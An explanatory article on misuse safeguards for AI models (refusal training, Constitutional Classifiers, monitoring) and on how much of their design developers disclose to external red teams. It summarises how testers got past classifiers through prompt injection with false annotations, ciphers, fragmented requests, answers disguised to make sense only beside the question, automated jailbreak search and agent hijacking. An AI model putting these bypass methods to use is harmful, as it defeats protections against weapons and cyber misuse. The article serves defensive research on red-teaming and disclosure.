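# Disclosing misuse safeguard designs to external red teams

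## Misuse safeguards and the people who test them

Misuse safeguards are the measures AI developers take to stop people from getting harmful help from a model, such as a production route for a chemical weapon or working code for an attack on a power grid. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse. Others operate outside it, including automated systems that screen requests and answers, account monitoring, and bans. All of them fail sometimes, so developers invite outsiders to attack them and report what gets through. A red team is a group of people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

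A red team that knows how a safeguard works can go straight to its likely weak points, but so could a criminal with the same knowledge. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, therefore have to decide how much of their safeguard designs to reveal, and to whom.

### One request through the layers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to scale up production of a restricted chemical. The product's safeguard stack is all the safeguards that stand between this request and a useful answer.

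One layer of safeguards is refusal training, in which developers train the model on requests it should decline until it also declines new ones of the same kind. The model will then usually refuse a plainly worded request for weapons help, but a determined user will reword it. A way of prompting that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Newer models resist jailbreaks better but are not immune to them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

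Classifiers are the next safeguard. They are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model they guard, that read requests or answers and block those that look harmful. An input classifier scores the request. If the score crosses a set threshold, the user does not get the model's answer, though the conversation can continue. For example, a blocked biology question to Claude Fable 5 goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If the request passes, an output classifier can score the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway.

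Some misuse shows only across many conversations, so developers also search past activity for suspicious patterns. They work partly from flags, which are marks that a classifier or monitor leaves on a request or answer. Enforcement rules determine when flagged activity leads to a human review, a warning or a ban. OpenAI also tightens safeguards before a ban for accounts that it rates as higher risk. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from these accounts, and the monitoring takes in more context. Monitoring after the fact works best against people who need many answers, because it cannot take back an answer the user has already read.

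*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes three kinds of safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, act against people who already have access. Access safeguards, such as bans, keep threat actors out of the system entirely. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new attacks appear.

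Access control can also give trusted people more access. A toxicologist or a professional penetration tester may have good reason to ask for what the classifiers block. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 is for applicants the company has vetted through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the two versions as identical except that Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists the successor model under the cyber program too. OpenAI likewise opened Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first.

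Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this stacking of imperfect layers "defense in depth". The user with the restricted chemical has to get the same request past refusal training, the input check and the output check, and then stay unnoticed.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ mostly in how much they unlock. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour and little else. Anthropic also recognises minor jailbreaks, which get responses that the classifiers would normally block but that were very unlikely to be harmful.

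The emphasis on universal jailbreaks assumes the attacker is a non-expert with a long project, who cannot check whether an answer is right and needs good answers at nearly every stage. Sharma and colleagues show this with a toy model in which a process has N steps and the attacker gets a detailed answer to each with a probability of 60%, the rate their most successful red teamer achieved. Over ten steps, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and it assumes that steps are independent and equally hard. It also fits experts badly, since an expert may be stuck on only one step, in which case a narrow jailbreak could be enough.

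Breadth is a matter of degree, so any test needs a cutoff. Sharma and colleagues gave their red teamers ten forbidden questions and counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail of the answer from a helpful-only model, a version that developers use for testing and that isn't trained to refuse harmful requests. A method had to succeed on all ten questions to count as universal.

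### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden. The chemical-weapons example that Sharma and colleagues published lists explaining the properties of household chemicals as allowed and purifying restricted ones as forbidden. Without the allowed list, the classifier learns to block chemistry in general.

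To create training examples, a helpful-only model then writes requests that cover all the categories, followed by harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic expands this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and has a language model invent further attacks. It also adds harmless text from outside contractors to reduce false alarms. When the threat changes, the company can edit the constitution, generate new examples and train again.

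The input classifier learns to sort whole requests. The output classifier has a harder job, because it must react before the answer is complete. At each token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates the probability that the *finished* answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens with the label y, harmful or harmless, the training penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid \text{first } t \text{ tokens})\big)$$

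The sum penalizes the difference between each running estimate and the final label. The first term, ordinary next-token prediction with a weight λ, only stabilizes training. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes the threshold.

The January 2025 results come from two systems that are often confused. The first was a prototype that 405 invited participants attacked in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's consumer site, too much for a commercial product. The second was a practical version with a separate constitution for chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a fixed set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model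 with refusal training alone. It added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on live traffic and 23.7% to computing costs. No human red team had attacked this version, and the computer-generated attempts were not changed in response to failures.

By January 2026 Anthropic had a successor to the earlier design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first attacked the old one and found two kinds of weakness. Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces that look innocent separately. Others disguise the answer so that it makes sense only beside the question, which an output classifier never sees. The attacks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Under two of them, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% respectively. But the gap between those results suggests that someone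 could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

Their answer was an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. It cut the weaknesses but cost half as much again to run, so they put a cheap screen in front of it. In the production system the screen is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, numbers that the model computes anyway. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic on to a second classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) gives the result. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, counting as "high-risk" any attack that answered more than five of eight forbidden questions at half the unguarded model's detail:

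| Design | High-risk attacks found / attempts | Found per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system with probe | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

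Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. The fall in cost is large and hard to dispute. The gain in robustness from the second row to the fourth is much less certain, because the last figure rests on a single find, and one more would have put the production system behind both of the designs above it. On false alarms, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals relative to the January 2025 system, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the earlier design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their own tests, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

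A footnote in the same paper reports that no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but expert red teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This difference matters more for disclosure than any figure in the table because it shows that a safeguard's apparent strength depends a good deal on who attacks it.

### Missed harm and blocked work

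A classifier scores each request and blocks those above a threshold. Because the scores of harmless and harmful requests overlap, lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more legitimate work. Sharma and colleagues fixed a maximum rate of false positives (harmless requests that the system blocks) and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within that limit. The unsellable prototype resulted from putting robustness first.

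Better classifiers reduce the overlap between harmful and legitimate requests but cannot remove it, since a researcher and a poisoner can use the same words. Growing a dangerous pathogen, for example, is a step towards making a weapon but also towards making a live vaccine. Anthropic handles doubtful cases with what it calls a safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably fine so that only those that look very clearly safe get through. For Fable 5, launched in June 2026, it made the margin wider than ever before and blocked almost all biology requests. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published by Understanding AI, reports that its writer asked the model "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker one.

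Two months later Anthropic had rewritten the biology constitution to carve out harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, this cut biology-related downgrades by about 85% by separating harmless uses from harmful ones more precisely. Anthropic later reported around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Fable 5.1, partly because it decided to let users search for software vulnerabilities with the model. Repairs can also increase false positives. After one reported bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

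Averages over all traffic also hide which users are most affected. A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, which most people will never notice, but blocked requests are not spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

### The outside testers

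Government institutes have the most privileged position. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. They tested several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4. They also bring knowledge of intelligence work and threat analysis that companies lack. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they saw far more of the design than any user does.

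Developers also hire specialists to test their safeguards. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests of its cyber safeguards from two organisations and automated attacks from Gray Swan, an AI security company. A contract can bind such a firm to secrecy and set the scope of its work.

Bounty programmes involve more people than expert teams do, with a wider range of experience. For the first Constitutional Classifiers bounty, Anthropic chose 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes. About 183 were active, and participants ranged from newcomers to professors. Anthropic values bounties for the volume and variety of their reports, and expert teams for finding subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

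Some researchers test safeguards without being invited. The reported Fable 5 bypass came from researchers at Amazon and led the US government to impose export controls on the model within days of its release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Such researchers have only public information, though that may be a good deal. Anthropic has published the architecture of its classifiers, the training recipe and the weights that combine the two scores. Sharma and colleagues nonetheless left out certain details "to preserve system security", and UK AISI accepts that developers need not share every commercially sensitive detail with everyone involved.

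A government institute, a contracted firm, several hundred bounty hunters and users the developer doesn't know all attack the same misuse safeguards. The developer has to decide how much to tell each of them about how those safeguards work.

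## The kinds of safeguard information a tester can be given

A tester's access to misuse safeguards can include information, instruments and exemptions. These are worth separating because they help testers in different ways and create different risks, but developers and testers often discuss access as a single quantity.

Information is anything the developer could write in a document. It includes the architecture (which classifiers run, in what order, and what each one reads), the content policy, known weaknesses, the classifiers' blocking thresholds, and the enforcement rules. Instruments are things the tester uses while testing. A developer can show live classifier scores or let the tester read the reasoning an AI monitor writes before giving its verdict. It can also lend a helpful-only model or a prototype of a safeguard not yet in the product. Exemptions lift rules that would stop an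 ordinary user. The developer might exempt the tester's accounts from bans, or switch off one component so that the tester can attack another separately.

A developer can withdraw an instrument or an exemption by changing something on its own servers, but information stays in the tester's notes and memory. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators who work for several AI companies could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Instruments and exemptions leak when someone steals the tester's login or the developer forgets to close the account. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, conclude that both problems make every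 type of access riskier.

Testers can also learn sensitive information from the instruments they are given. A tester who has watched classifier scores for a month leaves with a list of what gets through, and an attacker might want that list more than the design documents. *Lockbox* (2026), a paper on handling sensitive corporate files, describes the same problem in ordinary cybersecurity. Firms classify their red teams' reports as highly confidential because anyone who obtained one could repeat the attacks with little effort.

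### What each item gives away, and for how long

| Kind | Item | What a tester can do with it | What an attacker would gain | Roughly how long it stays valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Architecture | Aim at the gaps between components | A map of the same gaps | Until a redesign, often months |
| Information | Content policy | Tell a real failure from a permitted answer | The edge of what is allowed, and a list of what the developer thinks dangerous | Until the developer rewrites it and retrains, weeks to months |
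| Information | Known weaknesses | Skip old ground and check whether a fix covers variants | A working method, or a head start on one | Single flaw: a day to several weeks. Class of flaw: until a redesign |
| Information | Thresholds | Judge how close a request came to the line | Little without scores; with them, the room for error | As little as a day |
| Information | Enforcement rules | Estimate whether a real attacker would get caught while practising | How much suspicious activity goes unpunished | Days, if the developer wants to change them |
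| Instrument | Live classifier scores | See whether each attempt got closer | The same feedback, but only with live access | Until access ends; saved scores go stale at the next retraining |
| Instrument | Monitor's written reasoning | See why the monitor passed or flagged something | The considerations that sway the monitor | Until the developer retrains or re-instructs the monitor |
| Instrument | Helpful-only model | Compare answers with unrestricted ones | The harmful help itself | Until access ends; no patch applies |
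| Instrument | Prototype safeguards | Find flaws before launch | A preview of the next defence | Until the design changes, which may be long after launch |
| Exemption | Bans switched off | Keep trying without losing accounts | Nothing, unless they take over the exempt account | Until the developer restores the bans |
| Exemption | Single components switched off | Learn which layer stops an attack | Nothing, unless they take over the exempt account | Until the developer restores the component; findings last longer |

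Information about thresholds goes out of date fastest because each threshold is a single number that a developer can change without retraining anything. But the developer can only move it within a fairly narrow range without blocking too much legitimate work, so someone who learned last month's threshold can guess that the current one is close to it.

Knowledge of a single weakness stays useful until the developer fixes it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that adds every reported jailbreak to its training data and updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed a set of security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Ordinary firms can take several weeks to turn a red team's report into working detection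 rules, according to *Lockbox*, and they stay exposed in the meantime.

Fixing one attack doesn't always remove the weakness that made it possible. For example, Anthropic built the exchange classifier because its output classifier never saw the question, and blocking one attack that exploited this would have left others possible. It also restructured its architecture after government testers found a universal jailbreak, because it judged that patching that exploit alone would leave the underlying class of vulnerability in place. Redesigns like these take much longer than changing a number, so knowledge of a class of weakness can stay useful for a long time, though it eventually goes out of date. Cunningham and colleagues credit UK AISI, US CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI with attacking various versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and what a tester learned about an early version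 may not be true of a later one.

Some of the information in a content policy goes out of date sooner than the rest. A developer can change which questions it allows, as Anthropic did for biology within two months of launching Fable 5. But a detailed policy on biological weapons also lists the steps that experts consider most dangerous, and that information stays accurate however the classifier changes. Charnock and colleagues suggest showing biological content policies only to evaluators with strong security.

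A helpful-only model is the most dangerous item in the table, although it has almost nothing to do with how the safeguards work. A malicious tester could ask it for help with a cyberattack, the example Charnock and colleagues use, without having to break any safeguard. Testers need the model as a baseline, since Clymer and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both grade an answer by comparing it with the unrestricted model's answer.

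Leaked information is less useful to an attacker without access to the model. Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access would help someone bypass a model's safety controls. They rated ordinary querying "high", meaning that the attack is much harder without it. They rated evaluation results, which can reveal known vulnerabilities and defences, "medium", meaning that they make the attack easier but aren't the main way to carry it out. The ratings draw on academic research, publicly reported incidents and consultations with experts. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, but the ordering is plausible. Anyone with an account can already query the product, so the practical risk of a leaked document depends on how much it adds to that access.

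Of these kinds of information, an exemption from bans is the least useful to an attacker but can distort the test the most. If the developer bans testers as usual, they spend their time opening new accounts and find fewer weaknesses. If it doesn't, they can use methods that would get a real attacker banned. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer leave accounts open in the main test, tell testers when it would have banned them, and add a time penalty to their score for each ban. A separate team then tries to get round the identity checks that make new accounts hard to open, and the time this takes sets the size of the penalty. The result is a curve for each tester that relates time spent evading the safeguards, including the penalties for bans, to the number of harmful requests fulfilled.

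Under the same method, Clymer and colleagues want the red team to have at least the means of a novice attacker, whom they define as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. If means include knowledge, the developer should at least give testers everything an attacker could read in public sources.

A company can exempt testers from enforcement without giving them any information about its safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies protect good-faith researchers from account suspension and legal action, because fear of both was keeping some from doing or publishing safety work. The proposal did not include telling researchers how the safeguards worked.

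### Black-box, grey-box and white-box testing

Security testers classify tests by how much the tester knows. In black-box testing of a misuse safeguard, the tester sees what a user sees, including requests, answers and refusals, along with whatever the developer has published. Grey-box testing adds some inside information or signals, such as a description of the architecture or live classifier scores. In white-box testing, the tester has full knowledge of the design and internals, including the classifiers' weights (the learned numbers that determine what they flag).

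Terms such as "black-box" and "white-box" come from several fields that use them differently. Penetration testers, who are hired to break into computer systems, define them by what the tester knows. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Practice of System Penetration Testing* (2025) describes black-box testing as closer to a real attack but slow and more likely to miss things, and white-box testing as faster and more thorough but more expensive. Its claim that white-box testing virtually eliminates the risk of missing a weakness is hard to believe for any system, and especially for a classifier, because nobody can check every way of wording a request.

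NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings. This category also covers adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defences in place. A grey-box attacker might know the architecture but not the weights. NIST wrote these definitions for systems that classify or predict, such as malware detectors, and safeguard classifiers are among them.

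People who evaluate AI models usually define the terms by access to the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), black-box evaluators can send queries and read the outputs but cannot inspect the weights or intermediate computations, and most outside evaluations today are of this type. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI failures, gives "grey-box" another meaning. Its typical grey-box investigator is a company that runs someone else's model in its own product and has the logs, prompts and records of what the AI did, but not the model's weights.

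A tester may have read everything about a safeguard stack, including its architecture, content policy, thresholds and known flaws, but be unable to see the classifiers' weights. This is close to white-box testing under the penetration testers' definition and grey-box testing under NIST's. Classified by access to the model, it is black-box testing, because the tester can only send requests and read answers. All three labels are correct, so readers learn little from the term "grey-box" in a published result unless the result also lists what information and access the testers had.

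The labels also assume that there is one box, but a tester can have detailed access to a model and not to the safeguards around it, or the reverse. A researcher with full access to a model's activations may know nothing about the classifier that screens its answers. In Anthropic's production system the two overlap, because the linear probe reads the guarded model's activations, so access to the model is also access to part of the safeguard.

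Testers' starting knowledge also varies between companies. Anthropic has published so much about its classifiers that a black-box tester of Claude who has read this material may know more than a grey-box tester of a product whose maker publishes nothing.

### Model access, information and time

Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished "white-box" access to a model's inner workings from "outside-the-box" access to information such as documentation, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations. They argued that audits need both, and that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had.

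In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues published a taxonomy of the access outside evaluators can be given. They started from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which developers should give these evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the Code doesn't define. The taxonomy covers access to the model, information about the model, and the time allowed for the evaluation.

Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, evaluators can query the model before release, and they may also get a helpful-only version, the model's raw reasoning, and the ability to turn off the input and output classifiers. Grey-box access adds signals such as the probabilities the model assigns to words and the classifiers' responses, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access adds the model's activations and direct access to the classifiers,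 so evaluators can test the classifiers separately from the model.

Testers can be given four types of information: training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety mitigations. Each can be disclosed at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. Most of what a safeguard tester wants to know falls under safety mitigations. For these, the minimal level is a list of the safeguards in place, the types of incident the developer tracks and known vulnerabilities. The substantial level adds the architecture and thresholds of filters and monitors, and figures for how well they perform. At the comprehensive level, evaluators get direct access to the classifiers and to the data used to train the model to refuse, including sets of adversarial prompts.

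Charnock and colleagues then combine the three parts into three access levels, which they match to three standards in the EU code:

- Access Level 1 combines black-box access with minimal information, over at least 20 business days. They match it to "best practice".
- Access Level 2 combines grey-box access with substantial information over the same period or longer, for "the state of the art".
- Access Level 3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information over more than 20 business days, for "more innovative" methods.

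These levels aren't always consistent with the taxonomy behind them. Thresholds count as substantial information in one place and as comprehensive in another. Access Level 1 is supposed to come with minimal information, but it already includes the architecture of the filters and the logic of refusals, so "minimal" there is close to "substantial" in the taxonomy. Outside evaluators need these details because the EU code calls for them to assess whether mitigations work, which they can hardly do from a bare list. Access Level 2 adds access to the classifiers' responses but no further information about safeguards.

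The taxonomy also has gaps for safeguard testers. It omits enforcement rules and the lifting of bans, and it lists acceptable-use policies under internal evaluations, at the comprehensive level. These gaps arise because Charnock and colleagues wrote about evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model could do without safeguards. Safeguards interfere with those evaluations, so evaluators need a helpful-only model with the classifiers off. Safeguard testers need the classifiers on for most of their work, and the details of how the classifiers make decisions matter more to them than the model's internals.

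The third part, time, usually gets too little attention. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days that the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations. They argue that detailed documents lose much of their value in a short test, because evaluators are unlikely to have time to read and use them. A developer that shares its full architecture a few days before launch takes on most of the risk of disclosure but gets little of the benefit.

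Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer Access Level 2 now without significant security risk. They worked from public information about current practice and acknowledge that real arrangements may differ. The case for Access Level 3 is based on experiments with openly available models, since no outside evaluator appears to have tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Hurel and colleagues adopted the same three levels a few months later but defined them differently. They put input and output filters at Access Level 1, where Charnock and colleagues let evaluators switch classifiers off but not see the classifiers' responses. They put system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) at Access Level 2, whereas Charnock and colleagues count them as minimal. Two developers could therefore both promise Access Level 1 in good faith and give testers different things.

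### Hard cases

Suppose a developer gives a tester live classifier scores but keeps the content policy secret. She rewords a chemistry question, the score drops, and the product answers. She cannot tell whether she has found a bypass or asked something the policy allows, so many of her reports will be false alarms that the developer's staff will have to sort out. Withholding the threshold from her also protects very little, because she can work out roughly where it lies by comparing the scores of blocked and answered questions. With enough questions, she can also piece together a rough version of the policy.

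A tester who has the policy but no scores can judge correctly whether each answer is a failure, but she learns only whether the system blocked her, so she works more slowly. The policy is probably more useful than the scores to a developer that wants reports it can trust, and less useful to one that wants hard-to-find weaknesses and has people to check them.

Exempting testers from bans can also reveal information. In the test Clymer and colleagues designed, the developer tells testers each time it would have banned them. After a few notices, a tester has a good idea of the enforcement rules without being shown them. The developer could delay the notices or adjust the scores afterwards, but then testers would have less reason to behave as if the bans were real.

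The reverse case is a person who has information but no access to the system, such as a consultant reviewing a safeguard design on paper or, at first, a stranger with a leaked copy. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) studies how to find weaknesses in tools for AI systems from their descriptions alone, without running or querying them. Even black-box methods assume that the analyst can send a query and see the output. In security engineering, designers have long worked out from a system's intended behaviour how someone could undermine it.

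The stranger can then open an account and try out what he has read. He would know as much about the design as an official tester, but he would not have access to scores, monitor reasoning or a helpful-only model, and every flagged attempt would count against his account.

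## What government institutes were shown and what they found

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of how government institutes had used inside knowledge to attack their safeguards. These are probably still the fullest public record of such testing. AISI's short post *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* directs readers to both accounts. AISI says the companies gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but it reports no findings of its own. Nearly everything the public knows about the results therefore comes from the companies.

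Anthropic's work with UK AISI and US CAISI began as consultation and over about a year turned into standing access at several stages of model development. The institutes kept testing the Constitutional Classifiers after Anthropic released the models the classifiers protected. OpenAI's work with UK AISI on biological misuse started in May 2025. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for the user, and the August release of GPT-5. In July CAISI also tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI, but for product security rather than biological misuse.

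### What the companies handed over

As the companies describe them, the two packages overlap a good deal:

| Item | Anthropic, to UK AISI and US CAISI | OpenAI, to UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes before deployment | Non-public prototypes |
| Models with fewer protections | A range from completely unprotected to fully protected, with helpful-only versions | Helpful-only versions with certain guardrails removed |
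| Design | Architecture details and internal safeguards reports | Details of the safeguard design |
| Known weaknesses | Yes | Not listed |
| Content policy | Specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers | Internal guidance on biological misuse |
| Live signals | Classifier scores | The written reasoning of the monitor models |
| Exemptions | Not listed | Bans off, and some safeguards off selectively |
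| Contact | Daily in critical phases | Meetings about once a week |

The live signals differ more than the table suggests, because a classifier score shows only how close an attempt came, while the monitor's reasoning let AISI read why an attempt failed. The reasoning is probably more useful when the next attempt needs a different approach.

Anthropic also says that its range of configurations let testers develop an attack on a model with no protections, then refine it against models with progressively stronger ones. When the attack stopped working, they could attribute the failure to whatever Anthropic had added since the previous level, which they could not have done if they had faced all the protections at once.

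Neither company says it shared its blocking thresholds, its enforcement rules, or any classifier's weights. By NIST's definition the testing was grey-box, though a generous form of it. CyberScoop's news report on the two accounts, *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, lists training data among what the companies shared, but neither company mentions sharing any.

### Five kinds of weakness in Claude's classifiers

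Some of the institutes' attacks on early classifiers used prompt injection, which places instructions or claims in text that a system should only examine, so that they change its behaviour. Certain false annotations let harmful content evade detection entirely, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Other attacks disguised requests with ciphers and substituted characters. Anthropic says its improved detection recognises such content "regardless of encoding method", a strong claim. Four months later, Cunningham and colleagues reported getting past an earlier Anthropic design with disguised answers, although that design may have lacked these improvements.

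The testers also found universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences, which hid harmful text among innocent-looking pieces in a longer context. Anthropic adjusted its filters to catch these. Another universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that the standard detection missed, which led Anthropic to rebuild its architecture. Anthropic didn't say in its account what the new architecture was, but it may well be or include the exchange classifier, which closes gaps of this kind.

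The institutes found the last weakness on Anthropic's list using software they built to improve attacks automatically. Shortly before September 2025, the software had turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using the result to strengthen its safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced a possibly related technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against well-defended systems.

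Some of these finds hardly needed a briefing, since ciphers and swapped characters are among the first things jailbreakers try. To fit obfuscation to Anthropic's own defences, though, the testers had to know or work out what those defences were. Live scores probably helped most with the automated search, because software that improves an attack step by step needs some sign that each version did better than the last, and a plain refusal gives it very little. But Anthropic doesn't say which information led to which find, so this is guesswork from the descriptions.

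The institutes also criticised Anthropic's reasoning. They pressed the company on what evidence its safety claims required, how it monitored deployed models, and how quickly it could respond to a new attack. Anthropic credits them with identifying places where its threat models needed more support. For these criticisms, the institutes presumably relied much more on the internal safeguards reports than on scores or prototypes.

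### More than a dozen reports to OpenAI

UK AISI used a team of specialists in attacking AI systems and specialists in biosecurity to look for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's biological safeguards. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI also used AISI's earlier findings to build custom configurations for later tests.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering or train the classifiers further, and others exposed mistakes in how the product enforced policy. AISI had found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, partly by hand and partly with automated attacks, and OpenAI used them both to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement. Unless OpenAI kept some of these jailbreaks out of the training, good results on them are only weak evidence that the monitors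 would stop others.

AISI also tested the whole product as users encounter it and found that, in some configurations, malicious content could enter or leave without triggering moderation at all. A better classifier can't fix this failure. To an outside tester, it looks the same as a classifier examining the content and approving it. AISI could presumably tell the two apart because it could see whether the monitor had reasoned about the content.

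OpenAI reports AISI's view that the full system became substantially stronger over the summer. By the end, an attacker needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal attack that got past every layer, and triggered many flags while developing it. Monitoring would therefore probably catch a malicious user who tried this, and OpenAI would eventually ban the account. The wording implies that AISI could still break the system, but with more effort. AISI tested with bans switched off, so the ban is a prediction based on the number of flags, which OpenAI doesn't give.

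### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent covered ordinary product security, where the user is the person at risk. A thief could exploit an agent that can operate a computer and visit websites while logged in, even if the agent refuses every request about weapons.

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped the team understand its architecture, and CAISI later attacked the released version. The team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, partly by using ChatGPT Agent itself. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. According to OpenAI, CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, though CyberScoop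 attributes this belief to OpenAI's engineers. CAISI then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, an attack that takes over an AI agent through material the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

OpenAI's one-business-day fix to ChatGPT Agent isn't really comparable with the summer of work on the biological safeguards. A software flaw usually sits at an identifiable place in the code, and the attack stops working once an engineer corrects it. A jailbreak exploits how a classifier judges wording, so an attacker can always try other wording. Success is also easier to recognise in product security, because CAISI could tell whether it controlled the machine without a content policy. The ChatGPT Agent test is therefore weak evidence about how much to tell people who test misuse safeguards. CAISI benefited from early access, but OpenAI doesn't describe giving it the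 policy guidance, monitor reasoning or exemptions that AISI received.

### Whether the information made the difference

Every participant that has written about the safeguard tests says the access helped. Anthropic thinks its documents helped testers aim at the most valuable targets "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". OpenAI thinks AISI's access made the work more efficient and exposed certain failures that malicious users would find much harder to reach. AISI says its evaluations benefited. These first-hand accounts are some evidence that access helps, but none comes from a disinterested party. The companies chose what to publish. AISI tests under voluntary agreements and needs continued access, so it has a reason to praise openness and little reason to complain in public.

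Neither company reports comparing briefed and unbriefed red teams to measure how much the information helped. A developer could do this by giving two similarly skilled teams the same safeguards and the same number of hours, briefing only one, and recording when each found its first universal jailbreak. The lack of such a test is understandable, since few people have AISI's skills and a developer with a launch approaching will want all of them briefed. Neither company published figures, such as hours worked per find, that would allow a rough comparison.

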